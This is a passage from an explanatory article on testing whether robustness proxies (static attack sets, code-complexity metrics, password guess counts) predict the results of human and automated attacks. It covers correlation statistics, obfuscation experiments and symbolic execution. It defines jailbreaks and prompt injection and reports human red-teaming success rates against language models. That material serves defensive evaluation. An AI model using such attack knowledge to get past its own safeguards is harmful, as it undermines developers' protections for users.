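# Testing robustness measures against the results of human attacks

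## Robustness proxies and how they are tested

Robustness, in computer security and machine learning, is a system's ability to keep behaving as its makers intend while somebody tries to make it fail. The direct way to measure it is to have capable people attack the system, then record what they achieve. Developers cannot do this for every system and every new version, so they judge how hard a system is to break by using a *proxy*, a measure that takes less work than a real attack. For a program with copy protection, the proxy may be the number of branches in its code. For a password, it may be the number of guesses that cracking software would need. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is often the share of harmful requests on a prepared list that the model complies with.

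A proxy is useful to the extent that it predicts the *attack outcome*, which is whether real attackers succeeded within their budget, how long they took, or how many attempts they made. Similarly, a drug trial may track a "surrogate endpoint" such as blood pressure because deaths take years to accumulate, but the surrogate is worth tracking only where it predicts deaths among the patients in question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same condition to tests of AI systems.

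*A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) described measuring security as an important problem that "stubbornly remains open". The survey separates measures of weaknesses, defences and threats from measures of "situations", meaning what happens when attacks meet defences. Most proxies describe weaknesses or defences, but the outcome also depends on who attacks.

### Attackers, budgets and outcomes

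Human attacks are slow and expensive to run. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training OpenAI models to obey the higher-ranking instruction when two instructions conflict, used 127 paid remote workers to attack only three versions of one system. The workers averaged between 33 and 52 attempts per task and made around 34,000 attempts in all. The bounty for beating one version at one type of task was usually 510 dollars, shared by the successful attackers. Such a test also can't be repeated exactly, because attackers learn from the first test, the tricks that worked circulate, and the developer may have patched or withdrawn the model by the time of the second.

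An attack outcome means little without a description of the attacker. The *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what access they have and what counts as success. Under different threat models, the same system may withstand weeks of attacks by a stranger using a public chat window but fail within minutes against an insider who has a copy of the model's internal parameters. The *attack budget* is the time, attempts, computation and access that the attacker may use. Proxies also depend on assumptions about the attacker, which are often unstated. Pendleton and colleagues point out that a password's guess count holds for one cracking method. An attacker using another method may need far more or far fewer guesses.

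The most common outcome measure for language models is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that succeed under a stated procedure. Counting goals gives a very different figure from counting attempts. In *IH-Challenge*, human attackers beat the least protected version on 36.2% of their tasks, but only 1.5% of their attempts succeeded. A person or program called the *judge* decides whether an attempt succeeded.

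Two kinds of attack on language models appear throughout the literature. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and so makes the model act against its user's wishes.

*Human red teaming* means that people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. An *automated attack* is a program, often a language model, that generates attacks and tries them. A *static attack set* is a fixed collection of recorded attacks that testers replay against each new system, which takes even fewer resources than generating new attacks automatically. An *adaptive attack* is one designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. People adapt almost automatically once they see a refusal, but a static set cannot, which is one reason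 to doubt that the two will give the same results. When the strongest available attacker is a program, researchers sometimes use a resource-intensive automated attack as the standard and test whether a proxy that needs fewer resources predicts its results.

### What a proxy might predict

In a basic validation, the researcher scores several systems with the proxy before any attack begins. Attackers then work on every system under the same threat model and budget, ideally with random assignment and without seeing the proxy scores. Finally, the researcher compares the proxy scores with the attack results across systems.

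How closely a proxy must match the results of human attacks depends on how it will be used. A buyer choosing between two products only needs to know which is more robust. A proxy can rank systems correctly and still be badly wrong about how often human attacks succeed. Suppose that an automated attack succeeds on 1, 2 and 3% of its goals against three models, and that human attackers succeed on 20, 40 and 60%. The ranking is correct and the relationship is linear, but the automated rates are too low by a factor of twenty as forecasts of human success. To predict human success rates, researchers need to calibrate the proxy. They derive a conversion from systems that people have already attacked, check it on systems not used to derive it, and report the error in percentage points.

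A safety case for a dangerous capability may need a bound on the worst case, showing that no attacker within the threat model will do better than a stated figure. A successful attack proves that the system is at least that weak, but failed attacks are only weak evidence for a bound, because a better attack may exist. More testing reduces the chance of missing a failure through bad luck. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100, then by Kaur's calculation a tester needs 299 independent prompts before a clean result becomes less than 5% likely. For a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, the same standard takes about 30,000 prompts. Both figures assume that the prompts are drawn at random, but attackers search for prompts that work. A proxy's high correlation with the results of past attackers does not establish the bound either, since it gives no information about better attackers.

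### Measures of agreement

The most familiar measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For proxy scores $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Pearson's coefficient runs from -1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, but robustness data often follow a curve. If six systems have proxy scores of 1 to 6 and take attackers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to break, the proxy orders them all correctly, but the coefficient is 0.91. One extreme system can also greatly raise or lower the coefficient.

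Spearman's *rank correlation* avoids both troubles, because it replaces each score with its position in the order and then computes Pearson's coefficient on the positions. It is a number from -1 to 1 for how far two measures put systems in the same order. Where no two systems tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$. With ties, the analyst gives the tied systems their average rank and goes back to Pearson's formula.

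In an invented example, a proxy ranks six models from 1 (hardest to break) to 6 (easiest). Human attackers eventually break all six, and the time each model takes to break gives a second ranking.

| Model | Proxy rank | Human rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | -1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

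The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/210 = 0.83$, and no model is more than one place out. With only six models, however, agreement that looks this strong can arise by chance. Of the 720 possible orderings, 21 agree with the proxy at least this well, and another 21 agree equally well with the reverse of the proxy's order. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the proxy had no bearing on the outcome, is therefore 42/720, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

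Sometimes the outcome records only whether the attackers broke the system within the budget. The usual measure is then the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the share of broken systems that the proxy correctly flags as weak against the share of unbroken systems that it wrongly flags, as a cut-off moves along the proxy's scale. The AUC is the probability that the proxy rates a randomly chosen broken system as weaker than a randomly chosen unbroken one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Suppose that halfway through the budget the attackers in the example have broken models C, E and F. These make nine pairs with the unbroken A, B and D, and the proxy orders eight of them correctly, all except C and D. The AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Like the rank correlation, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling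 every proxy score would leave it unchanged.

### How many systems a validation needs

The British statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes correlations easy to plan for. The quantity $C=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ varies from sample to sample in a roughly normal distribution with variance $1/(n-3)$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ at the two-sided 5% level, a study needs about

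$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{C}\right)^2+3$$

systems, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For a true correlation of 0.6, $C$ is 0.693 and $n$ comes to 19.3, so the study needs 20 systems. A true correlation of 0.8 needs 10 and one of 0.4 needs 47. The formula is for Pearson's coefficient; a rank correlation takes a system or so more. Even a study of 20 systems that finds exactly 0.6 will have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, which is enough to say that the proxy has some value and not enough to say how much.

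Twenty systems is a lot to test when one comparison of three takes 127 paid workers, but the sample size for testing a proxy is the number of systems, not the number of attackers or attempts. *Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage* (Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) reports an engineering experiment that shows the difference. In it, 23 people assembled virtual models of molecules, and their times were compared with several measures of structural complexity, one of which correlated with completion time at 0.89. The usable data comprised 184 timings, but the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.98, as wide as expected from eight data points, because there were only eight tasks. Averaging over people also makes a proxy look more predictive. The same measure accounted for about 80% of the variation in the tasks' average times but 54% of the variation in individual times.

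### Faults that recur

A correlation can come out low because the systems in the study are too similar, a problem called *range restriction*. Suppose a proxy has a true correlation of 0.6 with attack outcomes across all models, and a researcher picks models whose proxy scores have only half the usual spread. Under the standard assumptions (a straight-line relation with even scatter), the expected correlation drops to 0.35, and detecting it takes about 60 systems instead of 20. When the range is extremely narrow, the correlation is close to meaningless. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* describes a trial of a blood-oxygen sensor on healthy young adults whose reference readings after exercise all lay between 96 and 99%. Changing one reading in twenty by a few points shifted the correlation noticeably.

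If a developer sends human red teamers only the versions that passed an automated test, finding no correlation between test scores and the red teamers' results shows little about the test. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who described a similar mistake, judging an entrance examination by how well it orders the candidates who got in, as a "time-honoured fallacy". Conversely, adding two or three very weak models to a set of strong ones will raise almost any correlation, but the higher figure doesn't help someone choose among the strong ones.

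A *floor effect* looks similar in the data, but here the systems do differ, and the measurement is too coarse to show it because most of them have measured failure rates at or near zero. Suppose two models fail on 0.1% and 2% of attacks. In a test of 100 attacks, the first will show no failures about nine times in ten, and the second about one time in eight. Groups of models then tie, and their order within the tie is noise. The floor effect may occur in the proxy, the human results or both. In *IH-Challenge*, the retrained model had a perfect score on a static set of prompt injections, so that test could not distinguish it from a better model, but human attackers still beat it 11.7% of the time on a different set of tasks. A harder test, a larger budget or a finer outcome measure, such as time to success instead of yes or no, reduces the floor effect.

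Then there is noise in the outcome. Two teams of attackers will not obtain the same result against the same system, and judges make mistakes. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between systems, and a researcher can estimate it by taking the measurement twice and correlating the two sets of results. Unreliable measures pull the observed correlation towards zero by a known amount, which the *attenuation formula* expresses:

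$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{outcome}}},$$

where each $R$ is a reliability between 0 and 1. If the true correlation is 0.8, the proxy's reliability 0.9 and that of the human results 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.54, and the study needs 25 systems where perfect measurements would have needed 10.

Hiring more attackers per system makes the results more reliable, but it may not be the best use of the money. Suppose the reliability of 0.5 came from five attackers per system, so that the 25 systems needed take 125 attacker sessions. Ten attackers per system would raise the reliability to 0.67 and reduce the number of systems needed to 18, but those would take 180 sessions. On these figures, it is cheaper to test more systems with fewer attackers on each, provided that more systems exist.

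Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this estimate can be far off when the reliabilities are low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a psychology paper, the true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. About a tenth of them were above 1, the highest value a correlation can take.

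The remaining fault is averaging the time to success over only the attackers who succeeded, which researchers are tempted to do because the others have no such time to report. In a hypothetical test, ten people attack model A with 40 hours each, and all succeed, after 11 hours on average. Ten others attack model B with the same limit. One succeeds at hour 3 and another at hour 5, two leave at hour 4 for reasons unrelated to the work, and six are still trying at hour 40. The average time to success is 11 hours for A and 4 hours for B, so B appears much weaker, even though eight of its ten attackers never succeeded.

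The data for those eight people are *censored*, meaning the researcher knows that success would have taken longer than the time observed, but not how much longer. Dropping these people, or treating their stopping times as success times, makes a system look easier to break than it is. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, keeps such cases in the data for as long as they were under observation. Its basic tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the successes in order of time and uses the fraction of people still trying who succeeded at each one. For model B, one of ten people succeeds at hour 3, so the chance that the model is still unbroken falls to 90%. At hour 5, one of the seven people still trying succeeds, so the chance falls to 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%, and stays there until hour 40. The area under this curve is the *restricted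 mean*, the average time that the model remains unbroken within the budget. It is about 32 hours for B and 11 for A, which sensibly ranks B as harder to break.

The restricted mean uses both successes and failures to give each system a single number that a researcher can correlate with a proxy. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to automated attacks on language models. They count attack strategies instead of hours, and record no success time for a goal the attack has not achieved by the end of its budget, because a success rate alone does not measure how much effort the attack took.

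Kaplan–Meier estimates assume that people who stop early have the same chance of eventually succeeding as those who carry on, which may well be false for human attackers. The assumption is reasonable for someone who stops because of illness. But an attacker who gives up at hour 10 because nothing is working had a worse chance than those who stayed, so the estimate will make the system look easier to break than it was. A validation that measures time therefore needs a record of why each attacker stopped as well as when.

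## Code complexity, reverse engineers and deobfuscation tools

A company that sells software gives every customer a copy, including those who want to remove the licence check, steal a secret algorithm or cheat at a game. Security researchers call this threat model *man at the end* because the attacker owns the machine that runs the program and can use any tools to take it apart. The usual defence is *obfuscation*, which makes a program harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Malware writers also use it against the analysts who study their code. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general, so developers can only hope to delay attackers. The protection has worked if the attack isn't worth the time and money it takes, or if a new version of the software comes out and the attacker has to start again.

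In 1997 Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low introduced two terms for the strength of an obfuscation. *Potency* is how much harder it makes the program for people to understand, and *resilience* is how well it withstands automated attempts to undo it. They proposed estimating potency without recruiting attackers, by using software engineering metrics to measure the program's complexity before and after obfuscation. Those metrics were originally designed to predict how hard a program would be for developers to maintain.

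### Counting lines and branches

The simplest complexity metric is the number of lines of source code. *Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures branching. For a single function whose flowchart has $N$ boxes and $E$ arrows, it is $E-N+2$. In ordinary code, this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The following function, written in C, sets a bus fare by age.

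```c
int fare(int age) {
    if (age < 6)
        return 0;
    if (age < 18)
        return 2;
    return 4;
}
```

It has seven lines and two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. An obfuscator could insert two more lines at the top:

```c
    if (age * (age + 1) % 2 != 0)
        return 7;
```

The product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the condition is never true and no passenger ever pays 7. Programmers call such a condition an *opaque predicate*, because its result is fixed but not obvious. The function now has nine lines, and its complexity has risen by a third, to 4. How much harder it is to understand depends on whether the reader sees the trick and crosses out both lines in seconds, or misses it and perhaps spends a long time looking for passengers who pay 7.

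Other changes don't affect the metrics. For example, renaming `fare` and `age` to `a1` and `a2` removes the only words that explain the function, but the number of lines and decisions stays the same.

### A student experiment on code size

Evidence that these metrics track what attackers achieve has been scarce. Regano, Canavese and colleagues looked for it in a study of 152 Master's students of computer engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, reported in *Empirical assessment of the code comprehension effort needed to attack programs* (2026; preprint November 2025). Most of the students (78%) had programmed in C for at least a year, and a fifth had worked as programmers, but about 89% had less than three months' experience of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its code.

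The attack targets were three small C programs: an arithmetic quiz, a converter from numerals to English words, and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers planted a bug in each that was easy to notice when the program ran and trivial to fix once found. The quiz, for instance, told users that correct answers were wrong. Nearly all the work was in finding the responsible line, so the task tested how well people understood the code rather than how well they could tamper with it.

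They then protected the programs with *control-flow flattening*, using Tigress, a free obfuscator. Flattening cuts a program into small blocks and places them all inside one structure, where a *dispatch variable* determines which block runs next. The order of the blocks in the code then no longer shows the order in which they run. One variant cut the blocks more finely than usual, another hid the changes to the dispatch variable behind opaque predicates, and a layered version did both. They also encoded the text messages in every protected version so that a student could not search for "Wrong!".

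After a 40-minute warm-up on an unprotected program, each student had 70 minutes for a program with one of the two variants and another 70 for a different program with both, in varying order. This produced 304 attempts. Students worked from source code on their own computers and could use any tools they knew except AI tools. Automatic tests on the repaired program determined whether an attempt had succeeded, and the researchers checked by hand wherever a student's report disagreed with the tests. The program sizes and success rates are given below, with the success rates taken from the preprint by Regano and colleagues.

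| Program | Lines, unprotected | Lines, one variant | Success, one variant | Lines, layered | Success, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic quiz | 219 | 361–426 | 64–76% | 1,024 | 33% |
| Number converter | 274 | 349–373 | 64–81% | 629 | 62% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 162 | 255–259 | 69–88% | 586 | 52% |

The warm-up was shorter and always came first, so it doesn't give a fair success rate for unprotected code. The experiment compares protected versions with one another. Layering clearly made the task harder. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were more than five times lower than with the finer blocks alone and almost three times lower than with the opaque-predicate variant alone.

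To test the complexity metrics, Regano and colleagues removed the program and the protection from their statistical model and put code size in their place. In the resulting logistic model,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-3.177\,L,$$

$p$ is a student's probability of success, $L$ is the size of the protected program in thousands of lines, and $a$ contains all the other terms, including one for each student and one for the order of the tasks. Each additional thousand lines therefore divides the odds of success by $e^{3.177}$, or about 24.

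The largest version has only 769 lines more than the smallest, so 600 lines is a more useful unit here than a thousand. Layering added roughly that many to the arithmetic quiz. An extra 600 lines divides the odds of success by $e^{3.177\times0.6}=e^{1.906}$, or 6.7. A student with a 75% chance of success has odds of 3, so another 600 lines would cut the odds to 0.45 and the chance to 31%. The slope has a standard error of 0.653, which gives a 95% interval of 3.1 to 14.5 for the 600-line divisor.

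The size model separated students' successes from their failures with an AUC of 0.894. A model that used the program and the protection instead of size reached 0.897, a difference well within chance (p = 0.72). The number of lines of code therefore appeared to predict success as well as the program and protection did.

### Students who ran out of time

Code size did not predict how long the successful students took. The fitted effect was an extra 1.5 minutes per thousand lines, with a standard error of 5.3 minutes. Tic-tac-toe was the smallest of the three programs under every protection, yet students who solved it took 11 minutes longer on average than those who solved the quiz. Layering added about six minutes, a result exactly on the 5% significance threshold. Regano and colleagues describe it as significant in one place and not significant in another. They conclude that complexity mainly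 reduces how many people succeed and has little effect on how long those people take.

That conclusion rests on averages that leave out the failed (censored) attempts, most of which lasted until time ran out. Two-thirds of the students failed the layered quiz, so the typical student needed more than 70 minutes. At least 64% finished the single-variant quiz, so the typical student needed less than that. The larger version therefore took longer to break.

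The students' accounts fit this reading. The researchers collected 456 reports on how students approached the tasks, discarded 83 as incoherent and compared the rest. Some students worked backwards from the faulty output, others followed the program from its beginning, and neither approach was clearly better. Protection did not change which strategy students used. The researchers infer that it slowed the same process down, and that some of those who failed might have succeeded with more time.

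### Nine versions and one large AUC

The experiment has a sample of nine for testing the effect of code size, one for each protected version. The model has a term for each student but none for each version of a program, so its standard errors account for variation between students but not between programs of the same length. The p-value for code size (below 0.0001) is therefore good evidence about these nine versions but much weaker evidence about other programs.

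Size is also confounded with layering, because the three layered versions are the three largest. The other six versions are between 255 and 426 lines long. Averaged over the two single-technique versions of each program, success was 79% for tic-tac-toe (about 257 lines), 72% for the number converter (361) and 70% for the quiz (about 394). Success fell as length increased, as the size model implies, but with around 50 attempts per program, a nine-point gap can easily arise by chance. Among the layered versions, students did worse on tic-tac-toe than on the slightly longer number converter. Regano and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether layering works because the techniques complement each other or simply because it adds code.

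The data also cannot distinguish one metric from another, because lines, branches and cyclomatic complexity rise together so closely that any one of them accounts for over 99.5% of the variation in the others. For a given program, cyclomatic complexity is the number of branches plus a constant (7 for the quiz, 5 for the number converter and 6 for tic-tac-toe). The researchers used lines of code because they are the easiest to count. Any other quantity that grew with the amount of protection would have worked about as well.

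The AUC of 0.894 is more puzzling. All attempts on the same version have the same code size, so a prediction based on size must give them all the same score. On these data, a prediction based on the code alone can do no better than rank the nine versions by their actual success rates, which gives an AUC of about 0.69 when calculated from the published rates. Ranking the versions by size gives roughly 0.66, so the rest of the 0.894 must come from something else in the model.

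The most likely source is the term for each student, which is fitted to that student's own two results. Someone who succeeded twice gets a high value, and the model then "predicts" two successes. Regano and colleagues do not state whether their AUCs include these terms, and they report no test on attempts held back from the fitting. A developer has the code but no past results for a future attacker, so 0.66 is the more realistic figure for a developer's predictions. The near-tie between the two models also means less than it seems to. If both models contain the same student terms, most of each AUC comes from those terms, which leaves little room for the code-size model to score worse.

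Students' ability seems to have mattered about as much as the code did. Of two models based on C quizzes the students took beforehand, the one using a 23-question quiz had an AUC of 0.702 and the one using a five-question quiz had an AUC of 0.711. If these figures exclude the individual student terms, the five multiple-choice questions predicted success slightly better than any ranking of the nine versions could.

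The researchers inspected programs under several other techniques and discarded those that looked too hard, so that enough students would succeed. This was sensible because the experiment needed successful attacks to analyse, but it limited the range to code that a capable student can often break in little over an hour. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether size still predicts anything among protections that take weeks to break.

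### Renaming and other changes the metrics miss

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, used shorter programs and a different task. They showed 50 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas a function and an input and asked them for the output. The students could use only pencil and paper. Each had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, which gave 600 answers in total. The 20 functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, had fewer than 15 lines before obfuscation. No student saw more than one of a function's five versions, and the researchers balanced the versions across students.

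| Version of the function | JavaScript | Python | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 21.3% | 52.5% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 26.2% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Altered control flow | 25.8% | 42.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 15.9% | 48.2% | 31.1% |

The percentages are shares of correct answers. In the last column, which combines both languages, accuracy falls at every step, but the total drop is weak evidence that more obfuscation means more difficulty. With about 125 answers per version, a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in eight, even if all the answers were independent.

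The results also differed between the two languages, which the combined figures don't show. JavaScript accuracy dropped by almost two-thirds between the original and the heaviest obfuscation, far more than chance would explain. In Python, students did better on every obfuscated version than on the original, although each gain could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that readers tend to guess what a function does when its names are familiar, and have to trace the code when the names are meaningless. The difference could also come from the software, because the researchers used a different obfuscator for each language. Either way, the strength of an obfuscation in one language did not predict its strength in the other.

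Complexity metrics based on lines or decisions would estimate the potency of renaming at zero, because renaming adds neither. Yet replacing the names in JavaScript functions halved the share of correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier series of experiments, published by Mariano Ceccato and colleagues in 2014, in which simple techniques such as renaming could hinder people more than complex ones such as opaque predicates. A metric that counts branches would rank the two in the opposite order, since every opaque predicate adds a branch.

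Nguyen and colleagues also measured cyclomatic complexity, but on the original functions. Their analysis therefore tests whether code that starts out complex is harder to follow, not whether the complexity added by obfuscation predicts difficulty. In JavaScript, accuracy fell steadily as complexity rose, while in Python it was highest for functions of middling complexity. They call the metric a strong predictor of difficulty for JavaScript, but later, more broadly, list it among the metrics that "failed to predict human effort".

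The evidence for both verdicts is weak. The researchers divided ten functions per language, all with a complexity between 4 and 8, into three groups, so one unusually tricky function could change the order of the groups. A broader test by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues (2021), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, gives stronger grounds for doubt. None of the 121 metrics it covered correlated strongly with how well people understood a piece of code, or with how well they thought they had.

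Students were generally less accurate on longer functions, especially when the obfuscator had altered the control flow. When names were meaningless, though, they did better on longer functions than on short ones. The researchers attribute this to the additional structure in longer functions, such as loops, which helps a reader work out what the function is for. If they are right, extra lines can make code harder or easier to understand depending on what else the obfuscator has done.

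Response times followed a different pattern from those in the Turin experiment. Students took 140 seconds on average for an original function and about a minute longer for its obfuscated version. These averages include the times of students who answered incorrectly. Accuracy tended to peak at moderate times, and the slowest answers were often wrong, so long times did not always indicate careful work.

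### Binaries and professional attackers

The participants in both experiments read source code. Attackers receive most commercial software as a *binary*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Compilers discard comments and most names, and may merge or rearrange parts of the program, so a metric computed on the source describes code that the attacker never sees. In 2006, Sutherland, Kalb, Blyth and Mulley published the first experiment with human reverse engineers. According to Regano and colleagues, it showed that source-code metrics are inadequate for estimating how long attacks on binaries take.

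This does not contradict the Turin result, because the attackers had different material. Regano and colleagues gave students the source code because skilled attackers can rebuild something close to it with a *decompiler*, a tool that translates machine instructions back into readable code. On that view, the experiment is the best case for the attacker. But rebuilding the code also takes time, and some protections are designed to make it take longer. Computing the metrics on the binary instead does not always work, since obfuscation can defeat even the best tools for parsing machine code, leaving a developer with no flowchart from which to compute them.

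In two controlled experiments in 2009, Ceccato and colleagues had participants understand and modify decompiled Java programs, some of them obfuscated. Later studies by overlapping groups extended this design to other protections. Viticchié and colleagues found in 2016 that merging several variables into one slowed student attackers by a factor of six. Such experiments measure potency directly by comparing people's results on protected and unprotected code. They show which protections work, but they do not establish that any metric could have predicted those results.

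One of the later studies involved *client/server code splitting*, which moves selected parts of a program from the customer's machine to a server that the developer controls. Students attacking a program protected this way succeeded less often and took longer. A measure based on line count would probably rate the program as easier to attack after splitting, because the code on the customer's machine is shorter.

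Professional attackers are rare and expensive, and many refuse to let researchers watch them work. In a study published in 2017, Ceccato and colleagues had professional hackers attack fully protected applications to learn how experts perceive protections and get past them. They followed it with a public challenge with a cash bounty, which had the same aim. The realistic conditions made precise measurement difficult, so the work offers no data comparable to the nine success rates from Turin for checking a metric.

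These studies' findings about experts give some reason to expect different results from them. Professionals rely on sophisticated tools and put much of their effort into locating the small part of a large application that they need to understand. That part is often no bigger than the programs in the student experiment. A line count for the whole application would therefore mostly cover code that the attacker skips. It also would not measure the difficulty of finding the right part, even though that search could take up much of the attack.

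A protection is also less effective against attackers who have experience with it. The Turin students were about 7.5 minutes faster on their second protected program than on their first, and one of them remarked that the code "looked similar to the first program". A professional may have seen the same obfuscator's output dozens of times and learned which parts to ignore, even though the code is no simpler by any metric.

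### Predicting attacks by tools

Resilience concerns attacks by automated tools rather than human readers. The best-studied of these attacks is *symbolic execution*, which software testers also use to find bugs. A symbolic-execution tool runs the program with an unknown in place of the input and records the conditions that the unknown must meet at each branch. In the bus-fare function, the path that ends with a fare of 2 requires an age of at least 6 and below 18. These conditions form the *path constraint*. The tool passes this constraint to a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and gets back an example such as an age of 10.

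Such a tool can easily remove the opaque predicate from the same function. The code reaches the fare of 7 only if the age multiplied by the next whole number is odd. The solver can establish that no such age exists, and the tool then drops the branch. The insertion raised cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 4 and might delay a human reader by several minutes, but the tool needs only one short calculation.

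In *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (2016), Banescu, Collberg and colleagues tested obfuscations against symbolic execution on more than 5,000 C programs and found that many gave little protection. One of these was *virtualization*, which translates the program into instructions for an invented processor and ships it with an interpreter that carries them out. This can make the program much harder for a person to read, since they first have to work out what the invented instructions mean. The interpreter also adds many lines and branches, but most of those branches depend on the translated program, which is fixed, and not on the user's input. They therefore add little to the path constraint, and the solver's problem may hardly change. Nesting one virtual processor inside another gives better protection but makes the program much slower and larger.

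If branches that don't depend on the input hardly matter to the tool, a metric that counts all branches should predict its performance poorly. Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner tested this in *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (USENIX Security 2017). They wrote a generator that produces random C functions of any desired complexity, obfuscated them, and timed how long symbolic execution took to break each program. They fitted regression models to predict that time from features of the software.

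Features of the path constraints were far more relevant than cyclomatic complexity and the other usual measures of potency. One of the best features was the number of *communities* in a graph of the constraints. A community is a cluster of points with many links to each other and few to the rest of the graph, so the number describes the structure of the solver's problem. The best model predicted the attack time in seconds with over 90% accuracy for 80% of the programs, which included several realistic hash functions (functions that scramble data into a short code).

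This validates a proxy in some ways much more strongly than the student experiments do. A generator can supply as many systems as the researchers need, the outcome is a time instead of a yes or no, and the attacker performs the same way every time. However, most of the programs were random, and real software may differ from them in ways that matter to the solver. The accuracy figure doesn't describe the other 20% of programs, and a developer would particularly want to know about any that were broken much sooner than the model predicted. The proxy also takes longer to compute than a line count, because path constraints come from symbolic execution and a developer has to run at least part of the attack to obtain them.

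These results also show why a metric can be valid for one attacker and fail for another: their methods have little in common, so different obstacles make their work difficult. A person reads names, recognises familiar patterns and can hold only a few values in mind, so renaming and length may both slow the work. A solver doesn't use names or tire, but certain kinds of arithmetic can stop it completely. For example, a good cryptographic hash function may be a few dozen lines around a single loop. Its cyclomatic complexity is low, and any competent programmer can follow it step by step, but a solver may never finish searching for an input that produces a given output.

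The attackers' goals differ as well. The Turin students had to find and change a faulty line, which they could do without working out which input leads to which output. An attacker who wants to recover a secret key from a program has to work that out. The same program could therefore be easy for one attacker to attack and nearly impossible for another who has the same tools but a different goal.

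### Language models as deobfuscators

Language models work on the text of a program, as reverse engineers do, and an attacker can run them on thousands of programs, as with deobfuscation tools. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) tested three models on C programs obfuscated with four transformations, including control-flow flattening and opaque predicates. The researchers trained each model on pairs of obfuscated and original code. In a second form of training, they added information from KLEE, a symbolic-execution tool, such as constraints and statistics about the program's paths. They then checked whether the recovered code compiled, whether it behaved like the original, and how readable it was.

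GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, performed best overall, and KLEE's output consistently helped the models preserve the program's behaviour. The ranking will be out of date by now, but the benefit of combining the methods matters for any resilience estimate. A protection that defeats a language model working from the text alone may fail once the model also has a solver's results, and one tuned to exhaust the solver may still leave patterns that a language model recognises. A score validated against only one of these methods is therefore weak evidence of resilience against an attacker who has both.

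According to Regano and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' understanding of what programs do was fragile and highly sensitive to superficial changes in names and structure. Newer models may be less sensitive. If the sensitivity persists, renaming would again affect the attacker without changing the metrics, much as it did with JavaScript and the Dallas students.

To find out whether complexity predicts where models fail, a researcher would record each program's size, branching and constraint features before the attack, then test which ones predict the share of programs that a model recovers correctly. Comparing models with each other does not show this. Such a study is far easier to arrange than a test with people, and it could cover more than nine versions, because programs are plentiful and software can often check automatically whether recovered code behaves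 like the original. Human attackers who use such models are harder to study. Regano and colleagues name this as the natural next step for their experiment, whose success rates describe students working without AI. With a model to explain the flattened code, the students who ran out of time on the 1,024-line quiz might have finished it, and the slope of 3.177 would then be different.

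## Password guess counts and professional crackers

The Turin experiment could test a metric on only nine versions of its programs. Password researchers have thousands of targets, and software can attack them all and count the guesses. Websites normally store each password only as a hash, which can't be reversed, so an attacker who steals a file of hashes guesses a password, hashes the guess and looks for a match. In such an *offline* attack, only the attacker's hardware and time limit the number of guesses. An *online* attacker types guesses into the login page, where the site can lock the account after a few failures.

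A password's *guess number* is how many guesses a cracking program makes before it reaches that password. It depends on the program and its training data, which are usually leaked passwords and dictionaries. If the program reaches its guess limit first, the guess number is censored at that limit.

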